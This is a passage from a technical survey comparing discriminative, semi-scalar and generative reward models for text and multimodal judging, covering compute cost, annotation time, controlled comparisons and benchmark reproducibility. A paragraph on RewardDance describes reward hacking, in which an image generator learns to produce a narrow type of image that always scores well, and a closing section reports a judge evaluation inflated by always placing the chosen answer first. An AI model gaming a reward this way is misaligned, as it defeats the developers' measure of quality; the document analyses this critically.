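Yang and colleagues timed joint and separate discriminative scoring with Molmo2-4B on one H100. With two answers, joint scoring was about 1.9 times as fast. With four, it was about twice as fast on images and up to 3.9 times as fast on video. The difference between images and video follows from the token counts. If the prompt has P tokens and each of N answers has A tokens, then, ignoring the extra attention cost of a longer input:

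```
speed-up = N × (P + A) / (P + N × A)
```

For a video prompt of 12,000 tokens and four answers of 100 tokens each, this gives 3.9. For the image example, with a prompt of 1,500 tokens and answers of 300 tokens each, it gives 2.7 with four answers and 4.6 with 16, and it can never exceed 6. On a sample of 30 videos, the time for joint scoring stayed almost constant as the number of answers rose from two to 16. In all these tests, separate scoring processed the image or video again for every answer, so reusing stored intermediate results would probably remove much of joint scoring's advantage.

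An inefficient implementation of a semi-scalar model can add more computation than the critique itself. Yang and colleagues ran MM-RLHF-Reward with two passes per answer, one to write the critique and one to score it. In the 1,800-token example, reading everything a second time raises the extra computation from 22% to 144%. A model with both heads could avoid most of this by keeping its intermediate results from the first pass. For four answers to a video question, Yang and colleagues estimate 2,937 trillion operations, or about 734 trillion per answer. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it because their software missed many of the visual tokens, and they scaled it up by a factor of 1.37 to match their measurements on images.

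In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues call their discriminative model very fast and say that R1-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward need much more computation because those two models write an analysis first. The paper gives no figure for this comparison.

Wang and colleagues measured how the choice of judge affects a complete training run. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on text prompts, with eight answers per prompt and judges of the same size:

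| Source of the reward | Training time, hours |
|---|---|
| Discriminative model | 8.2 |
| Generative model, probability of beating one reference | 10.5 |
| Generative model, all pairs | 13.2 |
| Generative model, all pairs, eight votes each | 15.2 |
| Generative model, eight references | 10.6 |
| Generative model, eight references, eight votes each | 11.8 |

Training times differ much less than token counts. A training run also includes writing the answers and updating the language model, which take the same time whichever judge scores the answers. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs while other parts of the training continued. Eight times as many judgments lengthened training by 15% with all pairs and 11% with references. These percentages refer to elapsed time, though, and the extra judgments still use computing power that could do other work.

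With eight answers and eight references, the judge makes 64 comparisons per prompt, while comparing all pairs of answers would take 28, so the saving from reference answers can't come from fewer comparisons. It may come from less waiting, since the judge can compare an answer with the references as soon as that answer is finished, whereas comparing two new answers requires both. Writing the references took about an hour on 16 GPUs, which the 10.6 hours appear to include.

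Training the judge also takes compute. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM on 128 A100 GPUs for 19.2 hours of imitation and 15.6 hours of reinforcement learning, about 4,450 GPU-hours in total. Developers do this training once, but the judge uses more compute for every answer it evaluates.

### Human time

Human critiques are slow to collect. The *MM-RLHF* annotators spent about eight minutes on a question with long answers, and at that rate 30,000 prompts would take 4,000 hours. The project probably used more, since 50 people working full-time for two months would supply about 16,000 hours. The eight minutes include time spent studying the answers, which annotators have to do before ranking them even if they give no reasons.

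In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues consider hand-written critiques hard to scale. Using GPT-4o to write them, as they did for their weaker version of MM-RLHF-Reward, replaces hours of human work with seconds of computation.

Comparing many answers in pairs also takes people a lot of work. To rank answers from 19 models to 497 video questions, Yang and colleagues used about 94,000 human judgments, or roughly 190 per question. Some preferences still formed circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Removing the circles meant discarding about 22% of the combined preferences.

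### When extra computation pays

A developer with spare computing power can use a larger reward model, combine several models, or have one model judge the same answers repeatedly.

Accuracy gains diminish as models get larger. Zhang and colleagues trained discriminative models based on several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Average accuracy on the three main multimodal benchmarks was 76.4% with three billion parameters, 80.1% with seven billion and 82.1% with 32 billion. Going from seven billion to 32 billion added two points but required about 4.6 times as many operations per token. With InternVL3, going from two billion parameters to eight billion raised the average by one point.

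Combining two models gave a similar gain with less computation. In a separate experiment with more training data, Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of two models, one based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the other on InternVL3-8B. The average accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 81.0% for the better model alone. Using two models roughly doubles the computation, but they don't have to generate text and can run in parallel. Weighting the models by their accuracy on a validation set did worse than a plain average.

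For generative judges, the best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek-GRM. Liu and colleagues compared repeated judgments by their 27-billion-parameter model with single judgments by much larger ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, was as follows, with "better half" again referring to the meta reward model's selection:

| Judge | Judgments per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, imitation only | 1 | 84.5 |
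| 27 billion, imitation only | 8 | 85.3 |
| 27 billion, with reinforcement learning | 1 | 86.0 |
| 27 billion, with reinforcement learning | 8 | 87.7 |
| 27 billion, with reinforcement learning | 32 | 88.5 |
| 27 billion, with reinforcement learning, better half | 8 | 89.8 |
| 27 billion, with reinforcement learning, better half | 32 | 90.4 |
| 236 billion, imitation only | 1 | 85.3 |
| 671 billion, imitation only | 1 | 88.4 |

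Liu and colleagues conclude that repeated judging can do better than a larger model, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of repeated judging from the effect of better training. With 32 votes, the small model matches the 671-billion-parameter model. However, the small model learned from 186,000 sampled judgments and had reinforcement learning, while the larger models learned from only 50,000 and had no reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, eight votes by the small model match the 236-billion-parameter model but fall three points short of the largest.

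The smaller model does not necessarily save computation either. The 671-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token. If all judgments have the same length, 32 votes by the 27-billion-parameter model take about 23 times as many operations as one judgment by the large model. The smaller model does need less memory. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 54 gigabytes, compared with more than 1,300 for the large model. Multiple votes need not add much waiting time, because the judgments can run in parallel. Liu and colleagues expect little added delay from about eight parallel judgments, but they also say that generative judges remain far less efficient than discriminative ones of the same size, which limits their use in reinforcement learning.

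The benefit of voting also depends on the task. On a set of problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, 32 votes raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy from 59.5% to only 60.4%. A single judgment with the correct answer in the prompt reached 91.6%. When a reference answer exists, supplying it is more effective than voting and takes far less compute.

Longer reasoning helps on some tasks and not on others. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes very long reasoning, on 300 RewardBench pairs and compared it with single judgments by DeepSeek-GRM on the full set. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the reasoning section (95.6% vs. 83.8%) but lower on safety (73.3% vs. 88.0%). It used many more tokens and did slightly worse overall. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-GRM's judgments longer mainly on reasoning prompts and slightly shorter on safety prompts.

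How developers combine the judgments also affects the trained model's performance. Wang and colleagues gave several methods the same number of calls to a three-billion-parameter judge and trained a language model with each. The model trained on the probability of beating a reference, averaged over repeated calls, won 30.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers. Majority voting over those calls raised this to 32.8%, and ranking the answers against one another raised it to 36.4%.

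### Moving the reasoning into training

Distillation, as in Z-Reward, limits the computation for written reasoning to training. The table shows how often the teacher, the student and other small models agreed with human preferences on Jin and colleagues' test set. Clear pairs are those whose human scores differ by more than half a point.

| Version | Tokens written | All pairs, % | Clear pairs, % |
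|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, the teacher | long reasoning | 89.6 | 98.9 |
| 9 billion, fine-tuned on human scores | 1 | 74.6 | 84.0 |
| 9 billion, trained like the teacher | about 750 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| 9 billion, learning to reason from the teacher | about 750 | 83.1 | 96.4 |
| 9 billion, distilled from the teacher's scores | 1 | 88.6 | 98.0 |

The distilled student is 14 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model, although both are the same size and write one token. It also does better than the two small models that write out their reasoning. In the fourth row, the small model wrote its own reasoning and the teacher rated each token. Jin and colleagues suggest that this worked less well because the teacher could only rate reasoning that the small model was able to produce. The distilled student only has to match the teacher's scores, not its reasoning.

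If the teacher writes 750 tokens and the input has 1,800, the teacher needs about four times as many operations per judgment as the student. On the H100 from the earlier example, a judgment takes the teacher about 12 seconds and the student less than a tenth of a second. Each image needs four judgments, one for each criterion. Distillation requires the teacher to write its reasoning once for every training image, so it is worthwhile only if the student then judges many more images than it was trained on.

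Training also substitutes for information that would take too many tokens to supply with each judgment. The human annotators used a guide with at least 15 example images for each of five score levels on four criteria. Jin and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 307,200 tokens for those images alone, roughly 170 times the input in the earlier example.

The student's fast score can also be used to train image generators. Because the student computes the score directly from the image, developers can calculate which small changes to the image would raise the score and adjust the generator accordingly. Jin and colleagues did this and had annotators compare images from before and after the adjustment on 400 prompts. The share of prompts on which annotators preferred the new image was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they preferred the old one.

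These results cover only generated images, and some of the student's accuracy may come from additional data, since a teacher can score images that no person has rated. A developer who wants to know why an image scored badly can run the teacher on it, but the teacher's explanation may not apply to the student's score.

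## Comparisons with the same data and base model

A reward model's base model and training data can affect its published score more than its design does. Liu and colleagues list two discriminative models built on Gemma-2-27B. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.1% on RewardBench and 56.6% on a set of tasks with checkable answers, while the model they trained on their own data scores 81.7% and 66.7%. When Zhang and colleagues tried different base models for BaseReward, accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench was 93.5% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 83.7% with InternVL3-8B. With the base model fixed, switching training datasets moved the score on VL-RewardBench from 35.9% to 78.7%.

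Researchers can attribute a difference between reward models to their design only if the models share the same data and base model. But "the same data" usually means only the same preference pairs and labels. Semi-scalar models and generative models that write out their reasoning also need text to imitate, usually from a stronger model. Many generative models also go through reinforcement learning, which the discriminative model in the comparison does not.

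### Three designs on text at 27 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues trained all three designs on Gemma-2-27B, with the same data wherever the design allowed it. They tested them on RewardBench, on two parts of a benchmark called PPE, and on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy with a single judgment, in per cent, was:

| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
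|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, pointwise | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Discriminative, pairwise | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Semi-scalar (CLoud) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Generative, pairwise | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| Generative, pointwise, imitation only | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Generative, pointwise, with reinforcement learning (DeepSeek-GRM) | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

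On questions with checkable answers, the discriminative models score five to seven points higher than DeepSeek-GRM, and the semi-scalar model scores 2.6 points higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that a discriminative model detects hidden features of right and wrong solutions, whereas a generative one has to reason well enough to find the error.

They also conclude that the models with a reward head do well on checkable tasks and fail elsewhere, but the scores only partly support this. The pointwise discriminative model also leads on human preferences, and the pairwise one has the best score on RewardBench. Both fall far behind only on RMB, by about 11 points. Without RMB, the two discriminative models would average 72.2% and 72.6%, compared with 70.2% for DeepSeek-GRM. The order of the designs therefore depends on one benchmark out of four. Wang and colleagues report in their RM-NLHF paper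 that GPT-4o produced the labels in RMB. A generative judge trained on another language model's judgments may share some of GPT-4o's preferences, though nobody has tested this.

DeepSeek-GRM's lead in the average also depends on reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, the pointwise generative model averages 68.8%, almost the same as the semi-scalar model and the pointwise discriminative one. The pairwise generative model also went through reinforcement learning, but it has the lowest average.

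The semi-scalar model scores between the pointwise discriminative model and DeepSeek-GRM on all four benchmarks. It may have had worse training data than DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the training text for both the semi-scalar and generative models, but Liu and colleagues discarded wrong judgments only for the generative models. They considered this impossible for the semi-scalar model, because its critiques contain no score until a reward head has been trained. Critic-RM avoids the problem by generating a score along with each critique.

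### Size and the generative design

Wang and colleagues compared models of different sizes on seven text benchmarks and concluded that discriminative models perform better at seven to eight billion parameters but that generative models gain more from size. Three discriminative models with eight billion parameters averaged 65.7% to 68.7%, and three generative models with seven billion averaged 57.6% to 63.4%. A discriminative model with 70 billion parameters reached 71.8%, only three points more than the best small one. Generative models with 32 billion reached 70.1% to 73.0%, 10 to 13 points more than their smaller versions.

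Both the training data and the base model vary in this comparison. The discriminative models are public models built on Llama, each with its own training data, while the generative ones start from Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Before any training as judges, the small Qwen model scored 52.1% and the large one 66.7%. This 14.6-point gap accounts for most of the apparent benefit of size. The small Qwen model is also a weak starting point, since a Llama model of about the same size, trained to reason in the same way, scored 57.6%.

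### BaseReward: three designs on images

The broadest comparison of this kind for multimodal models was done for BaseReward. Zhang and colleagues say they used one dataset and one training strategy for all designs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 preference pairs from R1-Reward's training data. GPT-4o wrote the critiques for the semi-scalar model and the reasoning for the long-reasoning model. The short generative judge follows Seed-1.5-VL and outputs only "1" or "2".

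The results below are in per cent. The first seven skills are from Multimodal RewardBench and the last three from VL-RewardBench. Each average weights its skills equally.

| Skill | Discriminative | Semi-scalar | Short generative, untrained | Short generative, fine-tuned | Long reasoning, imitation only | Long reasoning, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 65.1 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 77.5 |
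| Preference | 62.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 64.7 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| Knowledge | 69.5 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics | 78.5 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 83.1 |
| Coding | 49.3 | 52.3 | 59.6 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Safety | 42.9 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Short questions about images | 84.3 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, average | 64.5 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 72.5 | 82.2 |
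| Reasoning | 68.6 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 65.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| Hallucination | 78.4 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 85.7 |
| General requests | 79.8 | 65.3 | 44.2 | 77.1 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| VL-RewardBench, average | 75.6 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 71.4 |

The discriminative model has the best average on VL-RewardBench but one of the worst on Multimodal RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues also give each model an overall score, the mean of its two averages, which doesn't show this difference. They report 60.4% for the semi-scalar model, but the mean of its averages, 63.9% and 62.8%, is about 63.4%. The other five overall scores match the means of their averages.

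The scores in the last column come from outside this experiment. They match, to the decimal, those Zhang and colleagues list elsewhere for the published R1-Reward model, except that the VL-RewardBench scores for reasoning and general requests are swapped. A later re-test cast doubt on the published scores. The imitation-only column is a fairer comparison with the other designs, because none of them were trained with reinforcement learning either.

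### One skill decides one benchmark

Safety accounts for nearly all of the discriminative model's deficit on Multimodal RewardBench. Without the safety row, the averages would be 68.1% for the discriminative model, 68.3% for the fine-tuned short judge and 68.6% for long reasoning after imitation. The semi-scalar model's average would fall to 61.4%.

The safety row is also narrow, because without the hateful memes it covers only questions about a person in an image. The discriminative model gets 42.9% of these right, preferring the biased answer on the rest. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 77.6% right, so the base model already had some of the necessary knowledge. Zhang and colleagues attribute the generative models' advantage on safety and coding to what the base model knows. But a length preference could also explain the discriminative model's low score, since Li and colleagues found that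 scores on these pairs can depend heavily on answer length.

On coding, the discriminative model does no better than guessing. The untrained generative judge scores highest among the models without reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning lowers its score from 59.6% to 55.5%. The 200,000 pairs apparently contain little that helps any of the designs with code.

### Tuned heads and borrowed text

On VL-RewardBench, the discriminative model leads the fine-tuned short generative judge by 2.5 points, which is within the sampling error of nearly three points either way for such an average. The lead may also depend on the reward head. In the separate test of heads, the two-layer SiLU head averaged 75.6% on VL-RewardBench and a linear head averaged 70.3%. The discriminative model in the design comparison also scored 75.6%, so it probably used the tuned SiLU head. With a linear head, it might have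 scored below the short generative judge. Zhang and colleagues don't describe similar tuning for the other designs.

The discriminative model's lead over the models that generate text is much larger. On VL-RewardBench, the semi-scalar model scores 12.8 points lower than the discriminative model, and long reasoning after imitation scores 11.5 points lower. Long reasoning also does worse than the short judge, by 17 points on general requests.

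The two models that write critiques learned to do so from GPT-4o, which may explain their lower scores. As a judge, GPT-4o averages 62.4% on VL-RewardBench, with only 49.1% on general requests. The two models that imitated its text average 62.8% and 64.1%, while the two that learned from the labels alone average 75.6% and 73.1%. A model that imitates GPT-4o's analyses could pick up its judgment as well as its style. The similar averages may be partly a coincidence, because the scores for the separate skills don't match GPT-4o's closely. Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of writing a critique from the effect of learning to write from GPT-4o.

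Zhang and colleagues say that the original MM-RLHF-Reward did slightly better than their version because people wrote its critiques. In their tables, the original scores higher on Multimodal RewardBench (67.1% against 63.9%), but it averages 51.0% on VL-RewardBench, almost 12 points less than their version. The two versions also use different base models and training pairs, so neither difference isolates the effect of human critiques.

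### Whether more data closed the gaps

Zhang and colleagues continued with the discriminative design partly because they expected that it would not necessarily be worse than a generative model once it had training data for safety and coding. Their later experiments confirm this for safety but not for coding:

| Training data for the discriminative model | Safety | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 R1-Reward pairs, design comparison | 42.9 | 49.3 |
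| 200,000 R1-Reward pairs, data comparison | 38.2 | 57.2 |
| Tulu-3, 65,000 text-only pairs | 94.7 | 44.0 |
| Olmo-2, 378,000 text-only pairs | 85.4 | 49.0 |
| MMPR, two million multimodal pairs | 97.7 | 41.8 |
| Seven datasets combined, 2.8 million pairs (BaseReward) | 81.5 | 50.3 |

Training on several datasets unrelated to R1-Reward, including some that contain only text, raises the safety score above 80%. The weakness therefore came from the training pairs, not the reward head. The models may not have learned anything general about safety, however, because the score can depend strongly on answer length.

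The coding score stays close to 50% even with 14 times as many pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of coding preferences in their training data. That is plausible, although one of the seven datasets includes some material from SWE-Arena, a platform where people compare models on programming tasks. A model trained on that dataset alone scored 48.0%.

The first two rows of the table should be the same, because both describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the R1-Reward pairs. Their VL-RewardBench scores are identical, but their coding scores differ by eight points. The second row's coding score, 57.2%, is about as good as the 57.4% for long reasoning after imitation. This model's overall score on Multimodal RewardBench also varies, from 61.7% to 67.9% across three tables. Different ways of averaging explain part of that range, since weighting the skills behind the 67.9% equally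 would give 65.2%, but they don't explain the difference in coding. With this much variation, the discriminative model's small lead over the semi-scalar one on Multimodal RewardBench is weak evidence that it is better.

Zhang and colleagues did not train the generative designs on the 2.8 million pairs, so the final model cannot be compared with a generative one trained on the same data. Averaged over skills as before, it scores 71.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, one point less than long reasoning after imitation scored with 200,000 pairs. On VL-RewardBench, it averages 80.9%, almost 17 points more than that design. More data made the discriminative design competitive on the first benchmark and extended its lead on the second, but a generative judge might have gained as much from the same pairs.

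### MSRL's baselines at two sizes

To measure the benefit of their training method, Wang and colleagues trained two simple baselines for *MSRL*, one discriminative and one generative. Both learned from the same multimodal pairs for one epoch, first with a four-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 and then with an eight-billion one. The generative baseline outputs only a verdict, because the data contain no written reasons. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

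| Test | Discriminative, 4B | Generative, 4B | Discriminative, 8B | Generative, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 61.2 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.2 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Generated images, GenAI-Bench | 69.0 | 62.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |
| Answers about videos, ShareGPTVideo | 72.2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Generated videos, GenAI-Bench | 76.4 | 75.9 | 70.3 | 68.3 |
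| Generated videos, VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 78.2 |

This comparison is cleaner than BaseReward's because neither model was trained to imitate text. The models differ in their output layer and their input, since the generative judge sees both answers at once. At four billion parameters, the discriminative model does better on all six tests, though often by less than two points. At eight billion, the generative model does better on four of the six. Doubling the size raises the discriminative model's average score by 1.6 points and the generative model's by five.

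That agrees with the finding about model size in the RM-NLHF experiments, and here both designs use the same data and base models. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. On the generated videos of GenAI-Bench, both designs did six to eight points worse with the larger model, so we should expect differences of a few points between training runs.

In the scores for separate skills, the discriminative baseline does better than the generative one on safety at both sizes (80.3% to 77.2% and 88.6% to 84.3%), which contradicts the idea that discriminative models are inherently weak on safety. It also does slightly better on hallucination, as in the BaseReward comparison. But on general requests, the generative baseline leads by a little over two points at both sizes, whereas in BaseReward the discriminative model led by about the same margin.

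With eight billion parameters, the complete MSRL method scores 11.6 points higher than the discriminative baseline on VL-RewardBench, but it was also trained on 440,000 text examples that the baselines were not trained on. A fair test would also train a discriminative model on the 400,000 labelled text pairs. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that it could learn a good deal from them.

### Pairs that are not quite matched

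*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) released a discriminative and a generative reward model for text, images, video and other media. The two models differ in amount of training data and base model, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of their design. The discriminative model starts from MiniCPM-o-2.6 and was trained on 317,000 pairs. The generative model, which writes out its reasoning, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was trained through reinforcement learning on 10,000 samples.

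On the team's own benchmark, the discriminative model averages 74.5% and the generative model 69.7% across the seven tasks that both can judge. Their base models score 62.1% and 67.4% respectively when prompted as judges without further training. Training added about 12 points for the discriminative model and two for the generative one, but the discriminative model was trained on more than 30 times as many examples. The generative model still does better at judging generated images, scoring 71.2% against 67.1%.

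These figures leave out pairs that annotators considered ties. In a second test, the judge can also answer "tie", and the discriminative model's lead is partly an artefact of the scoring. A discriminative model needs a threshold below which a gap between two scores counts as a tie, and Jin and colleagues report its accuracy at the threshold that works best on the test data. The generative model outputs "tie" directly, without a threshold tuned in this way.

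The discriminative model is more useful for checking BaseReward's results by skill. On Multimodal RewardBench, it scores 79.3% on the bias questions and 48.5% on coding. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for IXC-2.5-Reward, another discriminative model, which scores 89.9% and 50.5%. Models from three teams, trained on different data, thus do well on safety but no better than chance on coding. Generative judges trained only to imitate text are not far above chance on coding either, so the available training data may limit both designs.

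### Regression against generation for judging images

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, make a more general case against reward heads. A multimodal model learns in pretraining to predict tokens, and they argue that adding a regression head, their term for a reward head, creates a mismatch with this ability and wastes some of what the model knows. Their judge of generated images instead answers whether one image is better than another, and the score is the probability of "yes":

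```
score = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, instructions)
```

The mismatch is smaller than it sounds because scoring by "yes" and "no" amounts to using a linear reward head whose weights are already meaningful before training. These initial weights should help most when training pairs are scarce.

Wu and colleagues compared a regression reward model with a generative one, each with two billion parameters, by using each to train an image generator. They tracked the average reward and its variance. Low variance late in training can mean that the generator has found a type of image that always scores well and makes little else, which is a form of reward hacking. With the generative reward model, the variance stayed higher and the reward grew more favourably, and Wu and colleagues conclude that this model is harder to exploit.

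The evidence for this is indirect. A probability lies between 0 and 1, while a regression score has no fixed range, so the two variances are comparable only after rescaling. High variance also doesn't show that the images are good. The generative judge also compares each image with a reference, the best of several images the generator produced before this training. Conventional regression models score each image alone. If the regression model in this test did the same, the result combines the effect of the output layer with the effect of having a reference.

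The judge's written reasoning can't directly explain the difference. The judge learned from a stronger model's explanations, some placed before the verdict and some after it. Wu and colleagues used the verdict-first format while training the generator, so the score was fixed before the judge could write any reasons.

Wu and colleagues also built a pointwise version that sees one image and no reference. It learns mainly from the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the probability of "yes", with a small additional loss for predicting the right word. Comparing this version with a regression model trained on the same data would isolate the effect of the output layer far better. They then enlarged the generative judge to 26 billion parameters and found that larger judges led to better images. Their training curves include no regression model of that size, so they don't show whether a reward head would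 have benefited as much.

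## Published multimodal scores and attempts to reproduce them

Controlled comparisons cover only a few models, so most claims about which design judges images best rely on published benchmark scores. The scored models differ in base model, training data and size as well as design, and some scores change drastically when another team repeats the test.

The fullest table by design is in *DT2IT-MRM*, from April 2026. Zhang and colleagues copied some of the scores from earlier papers and ran other models themselves. Leading judges of each design scored as follows, in per cent:

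| Judge | Design | VL-RewardBench, overall | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc / Acc+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT2IT-MRM | discriminative | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 / 71.7 |
| BaseReward | discriminative | 82.2 | 72.8 | 91.8 / 80.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | discriminative | 73.1 | 74.4 | 65.9 / 41.3 |
| MR. Judge | generative, trained as a judge | 75.5 | – | – |
| UnifiedReward-Think | generative, trained as a judge | 73.0 | 62.1 | 71.2 / 39.1 |
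| UnifiedReward | generative, trained as a judge | 63.0 | 65.7 | 79.4 / 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | generative, general-purpose | 70.2 | 75.3 | 68.2 / 41.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | generative, general-purpose | 66.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 / 65.2 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | semi-scalar | 50.2 | 67.1 | 82.0 / 63.0 |

A discriminative model has the highest score on every benchmark, beating the best generative judge by eight points on VL-RewardBench, four on Multimodal RewardBench and nine on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The semi-scalar model trails the leader by 33, 12 and 10 points, respectively.

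MM-RLHF-Reward does best on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which comes from the same collection as its training data. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also built MM-RLHF-Reward, attribute both this result and the model's poor score on VL-RewardBench to that shared source. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does equally well on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, though it is not known to have been trained on the collection.

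Discriminative models don't lead on every skill. On the coding pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, DT2IT-MRM gets 52.6% right, compared with 71.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Skywork-VL Reward, which is also discriminative, gets 62.0%, so the near-chance coding scores of other discriminative models don't reflect a limit of the design.

### Newer general-purpose judges

Also in April 2026, Yang and colleagues tested several general-purpose models that are missing from that table. They report macro accuracy for VL-RewardBench, on which DT2IT-MRM scores 77.0%:

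| Judge | Design | VL-RewardBench, macro | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' model, joint scoring | discriminative | 82.2 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5 | generative, general-purpose | 75.0 | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | generative, general-purpose | 70.5 | 82.4 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | generative, general-purpose | 68.6 | 78.2 | 70.0 |
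| Qwen3-VL-32B | generative, general-purpose | 67.1 | 79.0 | 78.8 |

On Multimodal RewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores three points higher than the discriminative model DT2IT-MRM, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B roughly matches it. Trained discriminative models are well ahead on the other two benchmarks.

The highest published score on Multimodal RewardBench, 85.6%, also belongs to a generative model. *Rationale Matters* (2026) describes this model, Proxy-GRM, which writes its own evaluation criteria before judging and scores 75.2% on VL-RewardBench. There is some doubt about how comparable these figures are. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter judge that selects and combines separate quality dimensions to make its scores interpretable. It scores 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, about the same as Skywork-VL Reward.

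Discriminative models don't score higher on newer benchmarks either. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which also includes generated and edited images. The model averaged 64.6% as a generative judge and 59.9% with their linear head. They trained the head on altered captions instead of human preferences, so a discriminative model trained on labelled pairs might do better.

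On Yang and colleagues' image benchmark, where the judge picks the best of four answers, GPT-5 gets 87.1% right and their discriminative model 62.5%. GPT-5 also wrote some of the candidate answers, so if people often ranked those first, a preference for its own style would raise its score. This can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's 71.2%, since that model wrote none of the answers, although a smaller Gemini model wrote some.

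### One semi-scalar model for a whole design

MM-RLHF-Reward is the only semi-scalar model in these tables, and no newer multimodal one seems to have appeared in 2026. Its low score on VL-RewardBench could be due to its semi-scalar design, its critiques, its 120,000 training pairs or its base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. When used as a judge without further training, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores 29.6% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 48.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of BaseReward and Skywork-VL Reward.

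UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think are more comparable to the semi-scalar MM-RLHF-Reward because they also start from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, at least in the versions that the same team used in its video tests. They score 13 and 23 points higher than MM-RLHF-Reward on VL-RewardBench. The order reverses on Multimodal RewardBench, where MM-RLHF-Reward scores 67.1%, UnifiedReward 65.7% and UnifiedReward-Think 62.1%. Much of that lead comes from safety pairs, and the three models average between 61% and 63% on the other six skills. The case against semi-scalar models is therefore much weaker than a gap of 33 points suggests.

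The base model matters less for DT2IT-MRM. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 82.5% on VL-RewardBench, 77.7% on Multimodal RewardBench and 91.2% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. BaseReward has the same base model and design and scores 82.2%, 72.8% and 91.8%, so the five-point difference on Multimodal RewardBench probably comes from the training data. Skywork-VL Reward also has the same base model and design, but scores nine points lower on VL-RewardBench. Scores within one design can therefore differ by as much as the best discriminative model's lead over the best generative one.

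Training data can also overlap with a benchmark. Li and colleagues found in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that 326 VL-RewardBench pairs, about a quarter of the total, overlap with the public training set RLAIF-V. BaseReward's training mix appears to include RLAIF-V. The DT2IT-MRM team removed overlapping samples from its data and still reached 83.5%, so overlap can't be the main reason for discriminative models' high scores.

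General-purpose judges are also at a disadvantage, because they receive only a prompt describing the task, while the trained models have seen hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, some from the same sources as the test. The judges' scores measure how well a developer can do without building a reward model, but not how well a generative model of that strength could judge after training.

### The re-test of R1-Reward

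R1-Reward was the strongest published case for generative judges with long reasoning. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues ran the released model again and got very different results:

| Benchmark | Published, % | Re-test, % |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 71.9 | 50.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 53.0 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc | 80.6 | 47.6 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc+ | 54.3 | 21.7 |

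They identify two faults in the original evaluation. The chosen answer always came first, so any preference for the first position would have raised the score, and a judge that always output "1" would have scored 100%. They also call the code that extracts the verdict unreliable, because it failed when R1-Reward got stuck repeating itself, which happened often.

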